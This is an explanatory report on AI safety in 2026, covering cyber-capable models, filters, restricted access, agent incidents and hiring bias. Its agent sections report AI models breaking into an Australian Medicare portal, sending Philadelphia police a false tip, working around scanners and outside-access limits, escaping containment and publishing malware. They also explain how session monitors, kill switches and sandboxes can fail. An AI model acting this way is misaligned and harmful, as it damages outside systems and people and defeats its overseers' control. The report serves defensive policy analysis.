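Both theorems show only that bad cases exist, not that they are common. Ball and colleagues designed a model specifically for the first proof and concede that it may behave in a contrived way. In the second, they could also choose what counts as harm. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography often become real ones. In 2016, for example, an attacker used a seemingly artificial flaw to steal more than $60 million through a program on the Ethereum network.

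The theorem is a good reason not to promise that a filter catches everything, but it doesn't justify switching filters off. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can recognise every computer virus, yet virus scanners have stopped a great many since. Anthropic's classifiers likewise stop most jailbreaks, whereas the theorem concerns models that nobody has built.

Sarah Ball has since worked on making filters more effective. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) shows that, under mild assumptions, a filtered system does worst on answers that score close to the blocking threshold. Ball and Haupt then trained four models to avoid such answers. One model's average harmfulness score fell from 0.19 to 0.04, and none of the four became significantly less helpful. The method depends on the model being able to give a clearly safe or clearly unsafe answer, but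 a correct answer to "find the flaw in this code" is likely to be borderline however the model words it.

Ball and colleagues conclude that good judgement has to be inside the model, because a separate filter can't supply it. Even that isn't enough for dual-use requests. If a defender and an attacker type identical words, no model, however intelligent, can tell them apart without more information about the user.

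### Project Glasswing and the release of Fable 5

Anthropic first tried to get round this by choosing its users. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave selected defenders access. It had no plans for a general release because of the model's hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

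The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Anthropic's description of the model also served as advertising. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI checked that description by combining about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Those benchmarks mostly measure exploit building, and the gain in finding flaws was less clear.

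In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline. But spending on finding flaws had also risen sharply, and older models might have found many of the same ones on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore probably did more to keep exploits from attackers than to keep flaws hidden.

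On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This is less restrictive than a refusal because defenders still get some help, while attackers get only what the weaker model would have offered anyway. But the approach relies on a classifier to decide which requests to divert, and within weeks a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards led to the US export controls that took the model offline.

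The classifiers also remain broad. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company's public models block most cyber work and that the company is still trying to reduce false positives for people writing secure code.

### Who gets through the screening

Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Every tier includes Anthropic's strongest models, and the tier determines how much the safeguards block. Glasswing's members move to the Specialized tier.

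A company can screen customers by asking who they are and what they want the model for, which provides some of the information missing from the request. It can also ban a customer who starts attacking strangers' networks. If screening cuts the share of attackers from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, blocking the request is right only if helping an attacker is at least about 100,000 times as bad as turning away a defender. Some attackers will still get through, because approved firms can have dishonest employees or have their passwords stolen.

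Access restrictions mainly disadvantage people without the backing of a large organisation. Organisations on Anthropic's developer platform or enterprise plan can apply for any tier, but independent researchers, open-source maintainers and people who hunt flaws for rewards can apply only for Defense Access. Yet volunteers maintain much of the code that large companies use. Anthropic (2026) partly compensated for this in October by launching a free service that regularly scans open-source projects with its strongest models. Maintainers receive the scan results but have less freedom to investigate for themselves.

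AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes. A security firm that fails their screening could lose customers to a rival that passes. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the ideal home for large security projects of this kind. Such a body would also judge applicants better than a company that sells to them.

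### How long restricted access holds

Screening customers protects people only while attackers can't get the same capability elsewhere. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model trained specifically to find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the download by two weeks to test its safety controls and let selected security partners use the model first. Two weeks gives software developers around the world little time to fix the flaws it could find.

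On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reached a similar figure for the previous version, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and one released nearly seven months earlier on a simulated attack on a company network. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. That is consistent with a lag of a few months, given how fast models are improving.

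Anthropic's researchers estimate a slightly smaller gap. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that a model with strong abilities like those of Mythos Preview had arrived within five months, without meaningful safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and would gain if governments grew wary of open-weight models, so this judgement needs outside support.

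*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI that tested GLM-5.3 on six recent releases of the Firefox browser. Using fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users, the model produced a working exploit for all six. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers had spent more than $100,000 in total. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed.

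Restricting closed models is worthwhile even if it delays malicious users by only half a year, provided defenders use that time to fix flaws. Some did. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months together. Some commentators still concluded that restriction was already pointless. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that nobody can keep the ability to find and exploit flaws with AI from malicious users any longer, which is probably right over a few years.

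### Repairs can't keep up

Unlike Mozilla, most open-source projects have no paid staff for this work. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible flaws, of which it estimated 6,202 were of high or critical severity, according to the trade publication Capacity. Independent reviewers judged over 90% of the serious findings they checked to be valid, but they had checked only 1,752, little more than a quarter of the number estimated to be serious.

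Confirmed flaws then wait for a repair. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that AI has found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to maintainers, so about 4% were fixed. The figure may be too low, because some reports could be recent and a maintainer can repair a flaw without anybody updating the ledger. But even if five times as many flaws were fixed, nearly four in five would still be open.

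Once a flaw is found, a maintainer has to reproduce it, write a repair, check that the repair breaks nothing else and publish a new version. Everyone who runs the software then has to install that version. A project that can repair five flaws a week gains little from a tool that finds fifty, except perhaps a better choice of which five to repair first. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd cites experts who also consider repair the real bottleneck.

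Counting discovered flaws can give false assurance, because a flaw remains just as dangerous until someone repairs it and becomes more dangerous if the report leaks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. In October, Anthropic acknowledged that the programme had not yet reduced the risk enough.

#### The race after a repair

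Publishing a fix also helps attackers, because the changed code shows what was wrong. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits from eight of them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the organisation usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. This delay offers less protection when a model can work out the details from the code.

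Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, then delivering them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which may still be too slow when an exploit takes less than two days to build. But speed also has risks, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

#### The PHP emergency

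In October 2026 a race of this kind involved PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers audited PHP with OpenAI and Google models and reported two critical flaws, and the project released emergency patches on 21 October.

The PHP2Shell flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

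By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The response apparently worked, although a careful intruder can stay hidden for months. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, takes the strain on emergency responders that month as a sign that the system was working, but it is also a sign that the system had little spare capacity.

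If the models that helped find the PHP flaws had refused the request, both flaws would have remained until somebody else found them, perhaps with GLM-5.3.

### What governments can do

#### Disclosure

People who find a flaw customarily tell the maintainer privately and set a deadline before going public, often the 90 days that Google's Project Zero made popular. This works much less well for a maintainer with 300 open reports than for one with three. Governments can't give maintainers more time, but they can make honest reporting safer. In 2022, for example, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research.

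Governments can also require companies to report exploited flaws. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

The main objection to reporting flaws to a government office is that spies, including the government's own, could use the reports to exploit flaws that haven't been repaired. China has required companies since 2021 to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and Western analysts suspect that its intelligence services use the reports. The EU rule carries less of this risk because it covers only flaws that attackers are already using.

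#### Repair deadlines

Deadlines work best where a government can order somebody to act. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers have exploited. Under a 2021 directive, civilian federal agencies had to repair newly listed flaws within two weeks by default. The list focuses limited effort on the flaws that matter most, but a flaw is added only after somebody notices an attack, and a model can build an exploit in a weekend, well before a two-week deadline.

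From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers to deal with flaws for as long as they support a product, normally at least five years. A manufacturer that repairs a flaw in an open-source component will have to share the repair with the component's maintainers. This could help more than any deadline, because companies that profit from the free code would do some of the repair work.

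#### Money for maintainers

No law can sensibly require volunteers to work faster, and the EU's act largely exempts people who write open-source software without a commercial purpose. These volunteers need money or paid help. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. At $150,000 per engineer, that would pay about 230 engineers for one year, and new flaws will keep appearing after the money is spent.

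Public funding could be steadier. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for work on open-source software, and in 2024 it financed an audit of PHP's core code that led to a number of repairs. Two years later, researchers with AI models still found two critical flaws, possibly in code that the audit didn't cover, so paying for one inspection isn't enough. Public funding can also be interrupted. Defenders everywhere keep track of repairs using a catalogue that gives each known flaw a standard number, and in April 2025 the US government came within a day of letting its contract for that catalogue lapse.

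Funders could also ask any company that scans other people's code on a large scale to send a tested fix with each report. Maintainers would still have to review the fix, since AI-written fixes can introduce new flaws, but they would have much less work left. Fixed software is also harder to break into, both for attackers who use open-weight models and for AI agents that attack without being told to.

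## AI agents that act on other people's systems

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website. People also use agents to attack computers on purpose, but nobody asked for this break-in, so screening customers would not have prevented it.

### When the response is an action

A parent who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot can still read the label on the bottle before giving the medicine, but an agent's response may be a command that a computer carries out immediately. If the command deletes a file, the file is gone by the time anyone reads the record, so any check has to come before the command runs. The command alone often doesn't reveal its effect. For example, whether it is safe to delete last year's backups depends on whether newer ones exist.

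A series of permitted steps can produce an outcome that nobody authorized. Suppose a company lets an agent read the payroll to check the totals, and also lets it publish pages on the company's website. Someone asks the agent to explain the company's costs to the public, and it posts everyone's salary. A filter that checked each step against the agent's permissions would have allowed it both to read the payroll and to publish the page.

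*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During an internal task, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions from the server that marked the work. When a scanner blocked its first attempt, the model worked around the scanner and told its user that it was doing so. Earlier models usually gave up when blocked and went back to the user. The persistence that helps a model with hard research problems also makes it harder to contain.

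### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a health research agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

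| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm the flaw in the portal | 88 |
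| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials have heard | 92 |

The known damage is small. The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw personal information or passwords, or deleted anything. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government confirmed the agent reached non-public files. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, was still investigating in late September, and that three other government systems may have been affected.

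Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach. The dates support his complaint, since OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach and its security team had the incident on record for at least 29 of those days. The earlier delay is easier to understand, because OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and test runs. OpenAI would not have needed that search if a monitor had caught the agent in June.

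### Claude on government websites and a police tip line

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported four kinds of misbehaviour by Claude on real websites. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that the owner had restricted or charged for, and evaded limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House. It didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

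Philadelphia's police identified themselves as the department that received a false tip from a Claude model. On 18 July the model filled in a form on the department's website for unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that it wrote, "I may have information regarding this case." The model had no information about the case. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

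*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) collects reports that the tip was marked as spam and apparently didn't divert any detectives. That was partly luck, since a more detailed false tip could have taken up days of police time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. A filter on the model's text would probably not have flagged the tip, because its wording was polite and ordinary. It was harmful only because a program with no information about the murder sent it to the inquiry.

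Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than four break-ins that Claude models committed during earlier cybersecurity tests. In the worst break-in, Claude Mythos 5 published malware in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic was also slow to detect the break-ins, finding one from January only in August.

### What better training achieved

Developers have tried to fix the models themselves. OpenAI found that its long-running model grew worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, and trained it to keep following them. Anthropic simulated the situation behind one of its incidents and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

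That is a large improvement, but a misuse rate of three in ten is still too high to trust a model with access to other people's systems. The simulation was designed to tempt the models, so the rate in ordinary work should be far lower. Anthropic admits that its tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None of those tests combined mixed signals about whether the target was real with a task that had no legitimate solution, so good scores gave false assurance about how the models would behave when that situation arose.

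### Restricting what an agent can reach

To apply least privilege, the company lists the actions the task requires and blocks everything else in ordinary software outside the model. An agent that could read web pages but not submit forms couldn't have sent the Philadelphia tip, whatever it had concluded about the case. An agent researching medical spending could have been limited to a list of approved public sources, without access to the portal's internal files.

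Separate credentials make limits on an agent enforceable. An agent that uses its owner's login can do whatever the owner can. If it has its own account, the company can restrict it to one task, let the access expire when the task ends, see in the logs what the agent did, and cancel the account without locking out the owner. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model looking for a missing resource went into its user's other machines without good reason, and tried to get into colleagues' machines but failed. An account limited to the task would probably have kept it out of both sets of machines.

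The third restriction is to cut off live internet access during training and tests. When the UK's AISI tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. Anthropic has suspended live access in its internal evaluations.

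In the four earlier break-ins, the instructions to Claude stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. A statement in the prompt could not replace actual disconnection, and Anthropic believes that the intended isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

Isolation also needs testing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes an offline environment for training and evaluation. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack it, they still found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. A company is much better off learning this from its own agents than from a foreign government, but the result is a reason not to assume that any sandbox is secure.

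### Approval before acts that can't be undone

Some tasks require an agent to publish, pay, delete or send. To catch irreversible actions before they happen, the software can hold the action, show a person exactly what the agent is about to do, and wait for approval.

When an agent publishes something, its operator cannot take it back once others have seen it. During an internal test, OpenAI's long-running model was told to post its results only to the company's Slack. It spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access and posted them on the public site GitHub, because the benchmark's instructions called for that. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the new method, and several later record entries built on it. This leak was harmless and even useful to them, but if the post had contained a customer's medical records, OpenAI could not have taken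 those back either.

Someone who gets 100 approval requests a day will soon click yes without reading them, so it makes sense for an agent to ask only before actions that are hard to reverse or affect outsiders. Under that rule, the payroll agent would have had to ask before publishing the page, and a person who saw it would have noticed the salaries.

### Judging the whole session

After these failures, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and changed how it monitored the model. The new monitor reads the whole sequence of actions so far and looks for signs that the model is evading a limit set by the user or the company. If it finds any, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can inspect the record and let the work continue if the alarm was false.

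OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more than the old safeguards, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill. The command timed out before it ran, so the low severity rating partly reflects luck. OpenAI restored limited access and reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks.

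Anthropic ran a similar check on three of its models' break-ins. Live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, these monitors stop an action before it runs, end the task and alert a human. A monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. A monitor that relies on the agent's explanations can repeat the agent's mistakes, so it should give more weight to the actions. Both companies tested their monitors on failures they already knew about, and new kinds of failure may be harder to catch.

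### A central halt

Once a monitor has found a problem, somebody has to be able to stop the agent. In September, a research model at OpenAI got out of a restricted training environment and the company's existing kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* presented a replacement that covers its research systems. The Chinese news site behind 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how it works:

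1. A monitoring model follows the reasoning and actions of each job. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or orders a stop.
2. For a stop, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as ended.
3. An agent needs fresh output from its model for every new step. Before producing any, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

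The refusal can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of looking them up at every request. OpenAI wants to make it instant. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until Control Room works again. This is the right default, since an agent could otherwise escape a halt by disabling Control Room.

A halt can't undo what an agent has already done, and a deletion takes far less than 35 seconds. A halt also depends on someone detecting the problem. OpenAI needed up to 54 days to notice the breach in the Medicare case, so a faster halt would have made no difference. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, therefore treats the halt as one of several protections, alongside isolation during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and further safeguards at public release.

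### Does Rice's theorem doom these monitors?

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) argues that checks on behaviour can never reliably govern what agents do, because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has such a property.

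No algorithm can perfectly check programs for the property "never deletes the customer database", because such a checker could also determine whether any program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do. For any program, someone could write a second one that runs the first in a sealed simulation and deletes the database only when the first finishes. Checking whether the second program ever deletes the database would then show whether the first ever finishes.

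So no company can build a checker that handles every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. But a monitor can be useful without meeting that standard. It can block whatever it can't show to be safe, although this will stop some harmless work. It can also wait until the agent requests a particular action, which is much easier to judge than everything a program might ever do. For example, it is usually clear whether a given command would delete the customer database.

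McCann accepts that filters avoid Rice's theorem by checking outputs one at a time, but then objects instead that words like "harmful" have no exact definition, so filters will misjudge some outputs. That is true, but the theorem is not the reason. These mistakes are a matter of error rates, which testers can measure and developers can reduce. McCann also concedes that layers of imperfect checks can make a system safe enough for many uses, although the remaining risk never reaches zero and each new layer takes more resources for a smaller gain.

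Under the proposed alternative, the agent's program must submit every action as a structured request, such as "send this email to this address", to a gate that checks whether the program has permission for it. If engineers build the gate properly, no action bypasses it. This is a strict form of least privilege, and it's well worth the effort for bank transfers or medical equipment.

The gate still wouldn't have protected the payroll. The agent had permission to read the file and to publish pages, so both requests would have passed. McCann makes the general point that a gate enforces whatever policy it is given, even a bad one. Writing a rule for every dangerous combination is impractical, because an agent with 1,000 possible actions can produce 10^60 different sequences of 20 steps. A monitor that reads the session and predicts where it is heading will sometimes be wrong, but it can catch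 combinations that nobody thought to forbid.

### What the restrictions cost

A false alarm is more disruptive with an agent than with a chatbot because it can interrupt hours of work. Suppose an excellent filter wrongly blocks only one harmless step in 1,000. An agent that takes 500 steps still has a 39% chance of hitting at least one wrong block (1 − 0.999^500). False alarms are another reason to judge whole sessions rather than single steps, because a monitor that tracks the agent's earlier steps is less likely to stop it over one odd-looking command.

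OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately cautious and has since reduced unnecessary interruptions. It has also accepted some lost work, because it halts the process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The article describes the overall burden as a substantial safety overhead.

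The other restrictions differ in how much they limit an agent's usefulness. Read-only access barely hinders an agent that writes summaries, but an agent that books travel is useless if it can't submit a form. Cutting off the internet suits tests and training, where saved copies of websites can often replace the real ones, but most paying customers want an agent that works online. The Medicare agent and the Claude models behind the October report were all running inside their developers' own operations. Isolation and tight permissions would have made such runs somewhat less realistic, with few other drawbacks.

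### Who has to be told

Services Australia had no contract with OpenAI and could not restrict the company's agent. It could secure its own portal, which had a flaw. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require everyone from developers to users to secure the systems they control. Otherwise, the owner of an affected system depends on the developer to say what happened. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed what happened, but they chose when and to whom.

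The law could set a deadline for notification. If OpenAI had been obliged to notify the portal's owner within 72 hours of recording the incident, its email would have arrived by 15 August, at least 26 days earlier. The duty would not have affected the first 54 days. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look hard for incidents, so the law would also have to require them to keep records of what their agents do and review those records promptly.

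Existing rules mostly don't cover these cases. The EU's requirement to give warning of exploited flaws within 24 hours applies to the manufacturer of the flawed product, not the developer of an agent that exploits the flaw. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days, but it defines those incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. A false tip or a test file on a government server would probably not qualify.

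A new reporting duty needs a threshold that excludes false alarms, which can number in the millions. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for incidents like its break-ins, a first scan flagged 9.2 million, and a closer review found only the four cases it already knew about. Regulators could limit reports to confirmed cases in which an agent entered, changed or sent false information to somebody else's system. The system's owner should be told first and in private, because a public report could show others how to get in before the flaw is fixed.

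Australia has set up a taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies, and the June breach has strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the federal auditor wants a narrower change, which would give Services Australia the power it now lacks to make outsiders report breaches to it when they involve Medicare or Centrelink (welfare) numbers. OpenAI says its agent saw no personal information, in which case this duty would not have applied to the June breach.

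The new law could require notice of any unauthorised access by an agent, whether or not personal data leaked. It should also specify where to send the notice. OpenAI's email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day, although the agency has a 24-hour security centre.

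## Discrimination in hiring software

Discrimination by hiring software may not appear in any single record, whereas an investigator can usually find an AI agent's break-in to a government portal in a log. Suppose software screens job applications, advances 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and sends everyone else a letter saying that other candidates were a closer match. Each letter is believable because employers turn down most applicants for most jobs. The difference appears only when someone compares the totals for men and women.

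### The four-fifths guideline and small samples

Since 1978, US agencies have used a rule of thumb to check for possible discrimination. They divide the selection rate of the less successful group by that of the more successful one, and treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a warning sign. In the example, 20% divided by 30% is 0.67, which is below the threshold. Lawyers call it *disparate impact* when a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anybody intended it.

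A ratio based on 200 applicants doesn't prove much, though. If the software gave men and women the same chance, a gap of ten or more people would still appear about 12% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.09, so women could be doing far worse than men or slightly better. The ratio is also 0.67 with 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, but it means nothing there because five people can't be divided evenly between two groups. With 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, chance would produce such a gap less than one time in a million.

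With large samples, the ratio can pass despite a large disparity. Selection rates of 30% for men and 25% for women give a ratio of 0.83, which passes, but with 100,000 applicants of each sex, 5,000 fewer women advance. The rates also have to be compared job by job, because if women apply more often than men for the most competitive jobs, a smaller share of them will advance overall even if the software treats both sexes alike.

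Few employers receive enough applications for one vacancy to measure a disparity well. A software vendor with thousands of customers handles enough applications across them, but it may not know the applicants' race or age.

### What hiding names leaves in

A model trained not to say anything offensive about a group can still discriminate against its members. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and Standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked the models to describe the speakers and match them with jobs. As *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises the results, the models were comparatively positive about African Americans when the researchers named the race, but negative when only the dialect suggested it. The contrast was especially sharp in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human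 feedback. The models also tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. A test for offensive statements would have missed this bias.

Those models are now several generations old, but researchers have also found bias against dialect speakers in some later ones. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning on 12 traits, such as intelligence and laziness. The models rated the African American English versions more negatively, and the gap grew when they were given both versions together, as they might be when ranking applicants. Naming the dialect made the bias worse, whereas naming the race had made the models in the 2024 study more positive. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports similar penalties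 in housing-related judgements across ten models.

Neither study measured hiring decisions. Most people write their résumés in standard English, so dialect probably matters more when software assesses a recorded interview or a chat.

Hiding names has a similar weakness, because models can often infer an applicant's background from other details. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. The versions differed only in a short section on community work, activities and interests, which hinted at one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds or at none. All of them listed English as the only language. Nine open-weight models identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the hints were explicit, but their accuracy on faint hints ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model.

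The applicants' backgrounds, as inferred by the models, hardly affected their scores. When Chen and Xiao asked for a suitability score out of 100, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points. Hiding names doesn't stop a model from inferring an applicant's background, but a model that infers it doesn't necessarily give the applicant a lower score.

The risk is greater when a company trains software on its own past hiring. Amazon abandoned an experimental tool that had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon edited the program to ignore such words, but couldn't rule out other forms of discrimination. Schools, addresses and gaps in employment can act as proxies for protected traits.

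### Matched applications

Researchers test whether a name changes a hiring decision by submitting two applications that are identical except for the name. Economists developed the method to study human recruiters. It works even better on software, which can process thousands of pairs without the suspicion or fatigue that can affect a recruiter's decisions.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports the largest of the recent tests. For each of about 6,000 real American job postings, the researchers created four pairs of applicants, each pair with one typically White name and one typically Black name. They prompted 14 language models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview for each applicant. Only pairs with different answers affect the gap in interview rates. GPT-3.5-turbo selected only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant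 in 443. The difference of 510, out of 24,024 pairs, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points.

| Who screened the applications | Date | Gap in percentage points | Group favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters in Boston and Chicago | Published 2004 | 3.2 | White |
| Recruiters at 108 large US companies | Published 2022 | 1.6 | White |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 | White |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 | Black |
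| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 | Black |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0.14 | Neither, within chance |

None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to remove bias overcorrected at first and then improved. Favouring Black or female applicants is still a problem, because US law also protects White people and men from discrimination.

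Newer models come closer to neutral. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall, and the rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, which is within chance. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found little or no bias in four models across 210 résumés, including against Indian surnames associated with particular castes.

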